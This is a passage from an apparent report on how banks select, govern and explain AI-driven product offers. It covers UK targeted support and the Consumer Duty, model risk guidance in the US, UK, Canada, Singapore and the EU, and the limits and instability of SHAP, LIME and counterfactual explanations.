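Targeted support is also a poor fit for models that score each customer separately. Eight respondents told the FCA that the high degree of personalisation AI allows was in tension with a regime built on groups. The FCA replied that it remained comfortable with the rules. Firms may not design segments so detailed that an adviser would regard them as a comprehensive consideration of one person's circumstances, and they must define the suggestions in advance. A propensity model could probably help decide when to contact people in a segment, but it could not generate a new suggestion for each of them.

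A bank must also not make a suggestion if it knows, or ought reasonably to know, of information indicating that the suggestion may not suit the customer. Respondents gave debt and vulnerability as examples, and some pointed out that the evidence might be in transaction histories. The FCA does not expect firms to search all their data, but a bank that uses payment data to find likely investors would have trouble arguing that it could not use the same data to notice returned direct debits.

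Data protection law still applies to targeted support. Of the 73 respondents who commented on direct marketing, 55 called the current rules a barrier to contacting customers with targeted support. The government has promised a change for workplace pensions, but a bank still cannot send marketing suggestions to a customer who has opted out.

### What the FCA has said about AI

The FCA has declined to write a separate rulebook for AI. It told MPs in late 2025 that it would rely on existing rules such as the Consumer Duty, as the law firm BCLP reports in *AI regulation in financial services* (2025). Firms therefore have to work out for themselves how the Duty applies to, say, a model that learns when a customer is most likely to borrow.

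In July 2026, a review by Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, recommended, among other things, that the FCA adapt the boundary of what it regulates, according to the FCA's summary in *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). The review also found that one in five British adults was open to letting AI make decisions for them. The risks it discusses include prices set for each individual and deceptive designs that adapt to the user, according to the law firm CMS in *The Mills Review* (2026).

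In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, focusing on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance, and operational resilience, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis republished in *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (LawFuel, 2026). The law firm expects closer supervision and advises firms to have evidence ready. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that in November the FCA addressed AI agents, including those built on language models. A company may need authorisation if its agent gives financial advice or arranges credit, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. A regulated firm remains responsible for systems it buys from others.

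### Can a bank rank by margin?

Suppose the bank has two funds that hold much the same shares. Fund A charges 1.5% a year and Fund B charges 0.2%, and offering either one has the same uplift. The bank's formula puts Fund A first because the bank earns more on it. If the customer invests 10,000 euros for ten years and the shares return 5% a year before charges, she ends up with about 14,000 euros in Fund A or about 15,970 in Fund B.

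Fund A might pass a narrow test of suitability, since its risk is the same. But European rules also require the bank to consider whether a cheaper equivalent would meet the client's needs, and ESMA expects it to justify picking the more expensive one. "We earn more on it" is not a justification. The other standards lead to similar answers for the funds, but most of them do not apply to the original choice between a loan and a savings account:

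| Standard | Applies to the loan and the savings account? | Effect on ranking by margin |
|---|---|---|
| EU suitability rules | No | The fund must suit the client, and the bank must justify a costlier equivalent |
| Regulation Best Interest | No | The broker may not put its own interest ahead of the customer's |
| SEC's withdrawn proposal | No | The firm would have had to neutralise the margin if it put the firm's interest first |
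| UK targeted support | No | The suggestion must suit the segment and the product must offer fair value |
| UK Consumer Duty | Yes | The bank needs evidence of good outcomes and fair value |

None of these standards forbids a bank from earning money on what it recommends. Under targeted support, a bank may limit its suggestions to its own products, and the FCA dropped a plan to make firms explain to customers how they are paid for the service. Some respondents had warned that firms might use the regime to market their own expensive products. A bank can reduce that risk by first removing unsuitable or poor-value offers, then using its profit margin only to choose between offers that are about equally good for the customer.

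For the loan, a British bank could start with the control group that it already needs for its uplift model. Suppose it shows the loan to 10,000 customers, of whom 800 borrow, and withholds the offer from another 10,000, of whom 700 borrow anyway. A year later, 60 borrowers in the first group (7.5%) and 35 in the second (5%) have missed payments. The offer therefore produced 100 extra loans and 25 extra borrowers in arrears. Assuming that it did not change how everyone else repaid, about one in four of the extra loans fell into arrears, a far higher rate than in either group as a whole. A bank with those figures would find it very hard to defend the ranking under the Consumer Duty, however well it could explain the formula.

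## What do supervisors expect a bank to understand about its own models?

A bank that finds one in four of its extra loans in arrears needs staff who can work out why its system chose those customers. Prudential supervisors have long asked for this kind of understanding as part of model risk management, the controls a bank uses to prevent harm from wrong or misused models. A bank can meet these expectations without telling customers anything, but it cannot give customers a true account of a model that none of its staff understand.

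The best-known text is SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. A shorter and looser letter, SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. In 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared six such guidelines from five countries, including SR 11-7, and found that only a couple mentioned explainability by name. The others imply it by expecting developers, validators, managers and auditors to do jobs that nobody can do well without understanding the model.

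### A propensity model from inventory to audit

Suppose a bank has built the loan model from the earlier example, which estimated an 8% probability that a customer would borrow if she saw the offer. The bank first adds the model to its inventory, a list of all the models it uses or is developing. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the text of SR 26-2, the agencies describe such a list as common industry practice and say that an effective one holds enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all of them together. At this stage the bank needs to know only what the model predicts, who owns it and which decisions depend on it. The bank can easily leave out a model that a marketing team built for its own use.

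SR 26-2 defines models as complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. The propensity model is therefore covered, but the rule that removes customers who are behind on their payments and the multiplication of uplift by margin probably aren't. In the earlier example, the customer saw the loan because of the margin, so a complete inventory of the bank's models could omit the step that best explains her offer.

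Next the bank gives the model a risk rating, which determines how much work everyone does on it afterwards.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that guidelines call for developers to document a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates wants the method to be clear to all stakeholders. SR 11-7 called for enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked. SR 26-2 mentions only that adequate documentation helps maintain continuity and track problems.

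For the loan model, a useful document would state that the training data came from customers to whom an earlier system had chosen to show loans, and that the model provides little information about anyone else. It would also state that the model's purpose is to predict who responds to a banner. Using the same score later to decide which callers the call centre passes to a loan adviser would be a new use, and SR 26-2 recommends that banks consider additional analysis before extending a model in this way.

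Validation comes next, usually before the bank first uses the model, and includes comparing the model's predictions with actual results. If the bank showed the loan to 10,000 customers with scores of about 8%, roughly 800 should have borrowed, and anything between about 750 and 850 would be consistent with the model. To check the uplift, the validator also needs the control group.

The other part concerns the design, where a validator most needs an explanation. Suppose the model passes the test of results, and the validator then finds that the input that raises the score most is the number of returned direct debits. The model is accurate because people who are short of money do borrow. A validator who checked only accuracy would approve it without learning that it selects the customers a careful lender would least want to prompt.

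The agencies call this kind of criticism "effective challenge" and expect the people who do it to have expertise, independence and enough standing to get changes made. A validator who cannot explain why a score is high will struggle to persuade the developers.

Somebody then approves the model, perhaps with limits on its use. Under many guidelines, directors and senior managers should understand models well enough to question them. The approver of a banner model is more likely to be a committee in the retail business, which needs a page explaining what the model does and when it fails.

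Once the model is running, the bank monitors it. If interest rates fall, for example, more people may borrow without a prompt, so the uplift could shrink while the propensity score still looks accurate. Frequent refitting adds a difficulty because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, nobody has settled what counts as a change to a model that updates itself as new data arrive. A bank that refits its offer models every week cannot validate them from scratch each time, but it could set a trigger for a new validation, such as a change in the most influential inputs. It would then need to track explanations as well as accuracy.

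Finally, internal auditors check whether all of this was done, and done rigorously. Under SR 26-2 they generally do not repeat the validation, so they rely on the others' records.

### How risky is a marketing model?

The rating determines whether the loan model gets all of this attention or almost none. Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality combines its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to business decisions, and its purpose. The agencies regard models that serve regulatory requirements or manage financial risk as riskier than others. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

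A marketing model scores low on purpose. Its exposure depends on what the bank counts. Suppose it makes a million loan offers a year with the response rates of the earlier example, and the average loan is 10,000 euros:

| What the bank counts | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All lending that follows an offer | 80,000 loans × €10,000 | €800 million |
| Lending that the offers caused | 10,000 loans × €10,000 | €100 million |
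| Margin on the loans that the offers caused | 10,000 loans × €400 | €4 million |

The agencies mention portfolio size as one possible measure, which suggests using one of the first two rows. A marketing department that wants quick approval will prefer the last row.

Supervisors' definition of model risk hardly covers harm to customers. SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences, including damage to a bank's reputation, whereas SR 26-2 defines it as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. If 2,500 people fall into arrears on loans they took only because of a banner, that counts as model risk only to the extent that the bank loses money.

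A bank's credit model, which predicts whether an applicant can repay, learned from earlier applicants, many of whom applied without a prompt. An uplift model that promotes loans brings in people who would not have applied otherwise, and they may default more often than others with the same credit score. The credit model could then be wrong about them even though nobody has changed it. The agencies ask banks to consider such dependencies when they assess the risk of all their models together. For this reason alone, a sensible bank would rate its loan uplift model as riskier than its savings uplift model, even if the two share most of their code.

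### The American change of April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued SR 26-2. The FDIC insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. The three agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks normally rely on their own governance, unless they have unusually many or complex models or unusual activities.

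The letter contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly more careful, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. A footnote in the letter has much the same effect. Supervisors may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

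The agencies also excluded generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, because both are new and changing quickly, but other machine learning remains covered. A bank that picks its offers with a neural network can consult SR 26-2, but one that uses a language model to pick them has to rely on its own judgment. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

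Much of what American supervisors had written about explainability was withdrawn at the same time. The OCC rescinded its handbook booklet on model risk, along with 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe the booklet, examiners using it were to assess whether model ratings took explainability into account. Where a model's soundness was hard to evaluate, they were to decide whether its level of explainability suited its use. The booklet also contained the OCC's definition of explainability. SR 26-2 retains a little of this in its passage on validation, where "interpretability measures" appear as an alternative when it is impractical to evaluate a model's theory.

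There is a good case for flexibility. The agencies argue that similar models can carry different risks at different banks, so a practice that works at one may be wrong for another. A validator who spends a month on the model behind a savings banner also has a month less for the model that sets the bank's capital. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require annual model validation, which suggests that some had been validating every year because they thought they had to. The promise not to criticise is not entirely new, because rules the agencies adopted in 2021 already kept examiners from citing a bank for breaching guidance alone. The law firm Davis Polk fairly describes the new approach as more principles-based.

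The exclusion of generative and agentic AI is harder to defend. Regulators can reasonably avoid writing detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months, but principles such as independent testing and a clear statement of purpose hardly depend on the technology. Banks now have more federal guidance on a regression model from 2010 than on generative and agentic systems, which they understand least.

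The weaker guidance also matters more for marketing models than for credit models. A lender still has to understand its credit model, because Regulation B requires it to give accurate reasons when it turns people down. No such duty applies to the model that selects a loan banner. Without the older texts to rely on, that model's validator may have little to cite when the marketing department asks why the model needs to be explainable.

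### Singapore's guidelines of October 2026

By contrast, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies. These include generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert. The legal position is similar to that in the United States, since breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence. But MAS may consider an institution's compliance when it assesses how risky the institution is, which gives banks a reason to follow the guidelines.

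Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations. Institutions should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage them from development to retirement, control the risks of third-party AI, and do all of this in proportion to the risk.

MAS set two dates, as Tan (2026) reports in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*:

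| Date | Part of the guidelines | What the institution needs by then |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2027 | Sections 3 and 4 | Oversight by the board and senior management, and systems for managing AI risk |
| 7 October 2028 | Sections 5 and 6 | Controls over each stage of an AI system's life, and the staff and capacity to run them |

MAS's November 2025 consultation draft placed explainability among the controls over an AI system's life cycle. If the final text does the same, a bank has until October 2028 to meet the expectations on explaining its models, but a year earlier it needs to know which models it has and how risky they are. This order seems right, since a bank must rate a model's risk before it can decide how much explanation the model needs.

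The draft based the rating on the AI's impact on the institution and its customers, its complexity, and how far the institution relies on it without human involvement. The rating then determined the degree of explainability expected, which mattered most where AI had a large effect on customers. A loan banner would have little effect on most people who see it, but an offer-selection system works with almost no human involvement, so the model behind it might well get a middle rating. According to *Singapore*, a note on the draft by the law firm Baker McKenzie, MAS meant the guidelines to complement its existing principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Under those principles, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe them, people affected by an AI-driven decision should have a way to ask about it, appeal and request a review.

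Under the MAS guidelines, an institution is accountable for the AI in the services it delivers, even if another company developed or operates it (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). Many banks buy their offer-selection software, so this may be the hardest expectation for them to meet. In a 2024 British survey, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

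Supervisors disagree about what to do in that case. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank must not treat a third-party model as fit for purpose unless it fully understands it. Japan's financial regulator accepts that validators may have to work with the best information available. Under SR 26-2, which is closer to Japan's position, a vendor may keep its code secret, but the bank should still learn about the model's design, development data and performance, and should monitor its results. For a propensity model the softer approach seems adequate, because the bank can compare the vendor's predictions with its own customers' behaviour. That comparison cannot explain an individual customer's score, so the bank should ask for the data it needs to do so before it signs the contract.

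The industry was broadly in favour. MAS reported "strong support" for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk, and ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry in Asia, welcomed the consultation. Proportionality is easy to support, but the scope of the guidelines is difficult. Because they cover every form of AI, a bank must identify and rate hundreds of small uses, which may or may not include basic statistical models. MAS extended the 12-month transition period proposed in its draft, allowing a second year for the more laborious half of the work. In March 2026 it also published a handbook with case studies, written with a consortium of 24 members that included banks and insurers, and it intends to consult on further guidance for AI agents in 2027.

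### Britain, Canada and the European Union

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published Britain's equivalent, SS1/23, in May 2023 and has applied it since May 2024. It applies only to banks with permission to calculate their capital using their own models, but it covers all of those banks' models, including those in marketing. It also closes part of the gap in the American definition, because it says banks should consider applying the relevant controls to fixed rules or algorithms that are complex and have a material bearing on business decisions. A ranking formula with dozens of margins, multipliers and exclusion rules would be a good candidate.

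SS1/23 is one of the few guidelines that mention explainability, which it counts as a factor in a model's complexity. Complexity and materiality together determine the model's rating, so a neural network could be rated higher than a scorecard that does the same job.

Canada's guideline, E-23, comes from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers. The November 2023 draft was the only guideline in the comparison by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues that explicitly expected validators to ensure that a model is understandable to the people concerned. The regulator issued the final version in September 2025 and will apply it from 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI methods. When a bank rates a model, it may consider the effect on customers and the model's degree of autonomy as well as the size of the portfolio, so the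 rating can reflect harm to customers even when that harm costs the bank nothing.

The European Union has no general guideline of this kind for all of a bank's models. Banks follow detailed rules for capital models and broad rules on governance. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including that the people who use such a system must be able to interpret its output. In November 2025 the EBA published a mapping of the Act onto banking and payments law, concentrating on systems that assess creditworthiness. The EBA found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, though banks and supervisors would need to do some work to integrate the two sets of rules. Under the Act, a bank can meet some of its duties, such as parts of the one on quality management, through the internal governance that banking law already requires.

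This means banks do not have to build two sets of controls for a credit model. It does not affect marketing models, because they are not high-risk.

Except under the AI Act, the bank assigns the rating itself, so the last column here is an estimate:

| Framework | What determines the rating | The loan propensity model |
|---|---|---|
| United States, SR 26-2 | Exposure and purpose | Low, unless it drives much of the bank's lending |
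| Britain, SS1/23 | Materiality and complexity, including poor explainability | Low for a scorecard, higher for a neural network |
| Canada, E-23 | Size, purpose, complexity, autonomy and effect on customers | Probably medium |
| Singapore, draft of 2025 | Impact, complexity and reliance | Probably medium |
| European Union, AI Act | Intended purpose | Not high-risk, unless it assesses creditworthiness |

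An international bank could use one model for the same banners in all five places and reach several different ratings. The easiest solution is to apply the strictest rating everywhere, though this creates some unnecessary work in the United States.

### How much explanation is enough?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that explainability is a matter of degree, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent". How much explainability is enough depends on who is asking and what the model is for. The Swiss supervisor, for example, looked more closely at explainability where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees or auditors.

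Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that, under guidelines based on risk ratings, explainability becomes most important for the models that lack it. Opacity raises a model's risk rating, and a higher rating brings more documentation, more validation and a stronger demand for explanations.

The effect may be less perverse than it sounds. A bank choosing between a scorecard and a neural network for its loan banners will consider the cost of the extra validation, and if the network is only slightly better, the bank will probably choose the scorecard. The demand fails only when the opaque model is much better and no amount of extra work could explain it.

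For those cases the BIS paper contains a proposal. Supervisors could accept a complex model that falls short of their explainability standards, provided that it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and supervisors would consider how risky the model's use was. The bank would also have to compensate with safeguards:

- frequent tests of whether the model gives stable results, some of them by outsiders
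- continuous monitoring of its outputs
- stricter control of data and more human oversight
- circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions

A bank should be ready to quickly stop using any model that could seriously harm the bank or its customers. For capital models, the paper suggests a more cautious approach, either allowing complex models only for some types of risk or setting a higher minimum for the capital requirements they calculate.

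The safeguards suit marketing fairly well. A bank can't do without a capital calculation, but it can switch off a loan banner in a minute and show everybody a general message. It could set a circuit breaker to do this if complaints doubled or new borrowers began to miss their first payments. Human oversight is the exception, because a bank can probably do no more than review a sample of offers every week.

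Proving that the complex model is better would be much harder. Suppose the network brings in 8.0 borrowers for every 100 offers and the scorecard 7.9. Over a million offers a year, at a margin of 400 euros per borrower, the network would earn 400,000 euros more. But the bank would have to make about 1.15 million offers with each model to tell the two rates apart by the usual statistical standards. Most banks could not show that such a difference exists, let alone that it is unambiguous. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite a Canadian report which cautions that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones. The waiver would therefore rarely apply to most offer models, and the bank would have to justify choosing the complex model or use the simpler one.

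An uplift model can perform better by the bank's measure and still leave the customers it identifies worse off. The paper justifies its waiver partly by the benefits to customers. A supervisor who took that justification seriously would ask for evidence on arrears and complaints as well as sales, much as the British Consumer Duty does.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also found that none of the guidelines they reviewed explicitly covers a bank's responsibility to the customers whom its models affect. Newer policies on AI do, and under them firms should tell people when they are dealing with AI, explain simply how it contributed to a decision, and give them a way to complain. The paper recommends adding these duties to model risk management because neglecting them could badly damage a bank's reputation.

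SR 26-2, published seven months later, includes no such duty. A bank can adopt one itself with little effort by requiring every entry in its model inventory to include the explanation a customer would get if she asked. A validator could then test that explanation along with the model, and a developer who could not write one would find out before launch.

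## How can one offer be explained, and how far can the explanation be trusted?

A developer who has to write a customer explanation for the loan model can build a model simple enough for people to see its reasons directly, or build whichever model predicts best and use a second method to explain its output afterwards. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew this distinction in 2019, and it now organises the field, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Financial firms often take the second approach. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the explanation methods firms used most in the 2024 British survey were feature importance and SHAP, a form of feature attribution.

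### Models simple enough to read

The simplest readable model is a scorecard with fixed points. A generalised additive model also adds up one contribution per input, but each contribution can follow a curve:

score = base + *f*₁(overdraft use) + *f*₂(car costs) + …

The developer can draw each curve as a chart, and a validator can read off how much the customer's car costs added to her score. A decision tree instead reaches a score through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether she used her overdraft this month. With any of these models, the explanation is the model itself, so the two cannot differ.

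Readable models have limits, though. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can follow only about seven rules, while the consumer loan score in Lower Saxony used 162 data fields. A purely additive model also treats each input separately, so it misses interactions, such as when overdraft use matters more for somebody with an expensive car.

They can also be less accurate. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained several models on a public set of 32,581 consumer loan applications, holding back 6,517 for testing. The simplest was logistic regression, the method behind many scorecards. Another was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The most complex combined five other models through a small neural network.

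| Model | Defaults missed (of 1,422) | Good borrowers wrongly flagged (of 5,095) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 473 | 570 |
| Random forest | 370 | 44 |
| Combination of five models | 364 | 40 |

Replacing the logistic regression with a random forest caught 103 more defaults and wrongly flagged 526 fewer good borrowers. Few lenders would give up that gain for a more readable model. The five-model combination caught only six more defaults than the random forest, which hardly justifies a model that is so much harder to explain. An additive model with curves might achieve part of the random forest's gain and stay readable, but Pratama and Tseng did not test one. They also studied only defaults, and the gap between models may differ when a bank predicts who will tap on a banner.

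### Splitting the 8%

SHAP takes its name from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide a prize fairly among players who had won it together. In a model, the players are the inputs and the prize is the difference between this customer's score and a typical one. The Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where *n* is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every group *S* of inputs without *i*, and v(S) is the score when the model knows only the inputs in *S*. The second bracket is what input *i* adds when it joins the group. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*. In effect, the inputs arrive in every possible order, and the formula averages what each one adds.

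Suppose the loan model has two inputs, the customer's overdraft use and her car costs. Her score is 2% with neither input known, 5% with only overdraft use known, 3% with only car costs known and 8% with both known.

| Order in which the model learns the inputs | Overdraft use adds | Car costs add |
|---|---|---|
| Overdraft use first | 5 − 2 = 3 points | 8 − 5 = 3 points |
| Car costs first | 8 − 3 = 5 points | 3 − 2 = 1 point |
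| Average (Shapley value) | 4 points | 2 points |

The two attributions sum to 6 points, the whole rise from 2% to 8%. SHAP attributions always sum to the total change, which is a large part of the method's appeal. On their own, the inputs would add only 3 points and 1 point. The other 2 points come from having both, and the formula splits them equally.

The score calculated when only some inputs are known depends on which other customers the bank uses for comparison. The model needs a value for every input, so the software fills in the unknown ones from a background sample of other customers and averages the resulting scores. If the bank drew that sample only from customers who use their overdrafts heavily, the customer's own overdraft use would explain much less of the score. American rules on refusing credit similarly let a lender compare an applicant with all applicants or only with those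 who just passed.

The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. For n inputs, an exact answer needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups for each one, which for the 162 fields in Lower Saxony is about 3 × 10⁴⁸. Faster methods exist for tree models, but for other models the software usually samples some of the groups and some of the background customers. Even sampling can be slow. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain predictions for 9,000 borrowers. At that speed, a million customers would take about 111 days.

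LIME, the other common attribution method, makes many slightly altered copies of the customer, has the model score them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that resemble her most. The fitted model might show that, for customers close to her, each extra 100 euros of overdraft raises the score by 0.3 points. This is the rate at which the score changes with small changes in her overdraft, whereas SHAP's 4 points measure how much her overdraft use shifts her score relative to the background customers. The two methods can therefore rank the same inputs differently without either being wrong.

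### What the split leaves out

The 4 points and the 2 points correctly account for the 8%, but the choice of offer also depended on the 7% and on the two margins. To see how far apart the two explanations can be, suppose the model that estimates the 7% uses the same two inputs:

| What the models know | With the offer | Without it | Uplift | Uplift × €400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 2% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | €2.00 |
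| Overdraft use | 5% | 4.5% | 0.5 points | €2.00 |
| Car costs | 3% | 2.5% | 0.5 points | €2.00 |
| Both | 8% | 7% | 1 point | €4.00 |

The savings account is worth 1.50 euros, so the loan ranks first in every row. If the savings estimates stayed the same, the bank would have shown her the loan even without knowing about her overdraft or her car. Overdraft use accounts for two-thirds of the rise in her propensity score but does not change which offer she sees. A message such as "we chose this loan because you use your overdraft" would pass a check against the SHAP output but give the wrong reason for the choice.

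A counterfactual explanation works better here if the bank applies it to the whole system. Counterfactual software normally searches for the smallest sufficient change in the customer's data, as in "if your debt had been 15% lower, we would have approved the mortgage". To explain the ranking, the bank has to include its own figures, such as the loan margin, in the search. If the loan margin were below 150 euros, the customer would see the savings account instead, because 1% of 150 euros is 1.50 euros, the value of the savings offer. This explanation is true, short and easy to check, but most marketing departments would be reluctant to send it.

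The savings account would also win if the bank earned more than about 133 euros on it, or if the customer's probability of borrowing without the offer were above 7.625% instead of 7%. It is not obvious which of these changes is the smallest. The loan margin would have to fall by more than 60%, while the 7% estimate would have to be wrong by less than two-thirds of a percentage point, which is an ordinary error. So the most honest counterfactual may be that the bank would have shown her something else if one uncertain estimate had been slightly higher.

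### Effects that nobody observes

That estimate is the hardest part to explain, because the bank never observes the same customer both with and without the offer. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests*, Singh (2026) fitted four kinds of uplift model to 13.98 million customer records from an online advertising dataset, in which 85% of people, chosen almost at random, received the advertising. The models ranked customers well. The 20% of customers ranked highest by the best model accounted for 77.7% of the extra visits that the advertising caused.

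One of the four methods also calculates a margin of error for each customer, and Singh ran it on a sample of about 280,000. For 98% of them, the estimated effect of advertising on their likelihood of visiting was indistinguishable from zero. The effect was clearly positive for 1.9% and clearly negative for 0.1%. The sample was smaller than the one used for the other models, so the margins may be wider than necessary. Still, a bank will usually be unable to support a claim that an offer is likely to make a difference to a particular customer, even if its campaign works well as a whole.

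Analysts can apply SHAP to the uplift instead of the propensity score. In the table above, overdraft use and car costs would each get a quarter of a point, so they matter equally for predicting that the offer changes her mind, although overdraft use matters twice as much as car costs for predicting that she borrows. A bank that buys a standard explanation tool may easily get an explanation of the propensity score when it wants one of the uplift. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) reviews a growing set of importance measures designed for effects, with examples mostly from medicine. These measures explain the model's estimate of the effect, so if the estimate is mostly noise, the explanation is too. Singh's own SHAP analysis found that an input named f8 mattered most, but the dataset's inputs are anonymous, so nobody can say what f8 represents.

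Offers are harder to explain when the system keeps learning. Many such systems use a contextual bandit, a method that picks an option and uses the response to adjust its next choice. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the method learns nothing about the options it did not choose, so it sometimes has to try ones that do not look best. It can do this by making random offers or by favouring options whose results are still uncertain, according to *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025). A customer might therefore see a pension product because the bank has little data on how people like her respond to it. Her data played a part, but applying SHAP or LIME to the propensity model would not reveal that reason.

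The recommendation system in *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (2025) first applies a set of constraints. A neural network that continually refines its policy then makes the final choice between raising a client's engagement, preventing its departure and selling it more. Because the network keeps changing, if a customer asks in March about an offer from January, an explanation computed on the March version may describe a different model from the one that chose the offer.

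### The same customer, explained twice

An explanation should at least stay the same if nothing else changes. Hwang, Lee and colleagues tested this by training a model once and running SHAP five times on each borrower, with a different random sample of 100 background customers each time. The worst result came from a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset from which they used 45,000 borrowers and ten inputs. The most important input differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs for the same borrower. The prediction stayed the same throughout, so a refused applicant could have received different main reasons on different days.

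The problem was much smaller on a German credit dataset with 988 records, where the leading input stayed first in about 96 to 97% of runs. Explanations seem least stable when several inputs matter about equally, because a slight change then reorders them. A confident prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation.

Summarising the background customers into a few clusters made the runs agree much more closely, but on Give Me Some Credit the top three inputs then often differed from those that SHAP gives with the full background. A bank could also fix the random seed, so that the software draws the same sample every time. A customer who asked twice would then get the same answer both times, but that answer would be no more reliable than before.

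Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on 30,000 credit card accounts from Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate. The credit limit was the most important input in 96 of them, but the ranking of some other inputs varied widely. One mid-ranked input, which recorded whether a customer had carried a balance in a particular month, took 25 different ranks between 15th and 61st. Lin and Wang warn lenders against relying on unstable inputs when giving customers reasons for a decision.

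Lin and Wang's top inputs look far more stable than those of Hwang, Lee and colleagues, but the two results do not conflict. Lin and Wang added up each input's importance over all customers, which averages out much of the noise, while Hwang, Lee and colleagues looked at one borrower at a time. A validator who sees a stable ranking across all customers should therefore still test individual explanations, because customers receive those.

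### Methods that disagree

SHAP and LIME can rank the same model's inputs differently. When Pratama and Tseng applied both to their five-model combination, the two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs but only one of their top three. LIME's most important input, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), which used German credit data, LIME shared only six of its top inputs with several versions of SHAP. A bank that gives customers a single main reason can therefore change that reason by switching methods.

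The direction of an effect can be just as hard to state. In Pratama and Tseng's model, income pushed the predicted risk one way for 53% of the applicants they examined and the other way for the rest. Some of this variation is reasonable, since the same income can suggest low risk for a small loan and high risk for a large one. But a bank can't use a fixed sentence such as "your income counted in your favour" for every applicant whose income ranks high.

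Grouping inputs raises another problem. Customers do not want 162 attributions, so a bank will want to combine, say, a salary field and a rent field into "your monthly budget". *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the Shapley value of a group generally differs from the sum of its members' values. Suppose a score rises by 6 points only if the model knows a customer's salary, rent and car costs together. If the bank treats the three inputs separately, each gets 2 points, so salary and rent together get 4. If it treats salary and rent as one input from the start, there are only two inputs and the budget gets 3. Both calculations are correct, and a bank has to choose its groups before it computes the values.

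Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. A partial remedy is to test explanation methods on artificial data, where the researcher wrote the rule and so knows the true answer. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark that used both artificial and real data, found that no attribution method was best in all conditions. It recommends choosing a method by measured accuracy instead of reputation.

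### Accurate about the model, misleading about the decision

An attribution can also describe the model accurately and still omit an important reason for the decision. In Pratama and Tseng's data, the lender had already graded each loan, partly on the applicant's past defaults. Their combined model relied on the grade, so the separate input for past defaults came 16th out of 17 in the SHAP ranking. A refusal letter based on that ranking would leave out an applicant's past default, even though it had lowered her grade and so contributed to the refusal. Offer-selection systems contain many such composite inputs, including estimated income and customer segments.

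How a bank prepares its data can have a similar effect. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, used American census data to predict whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars. For one person, age was the most important input when entered as a number, but it fell to fifth when the researchers grouped ages into twelve ranges and kept the model the same. Across their experiments, age's rank moved by as much as 20 places, and merging some racial categories reduced the importance of race to almost nothing.

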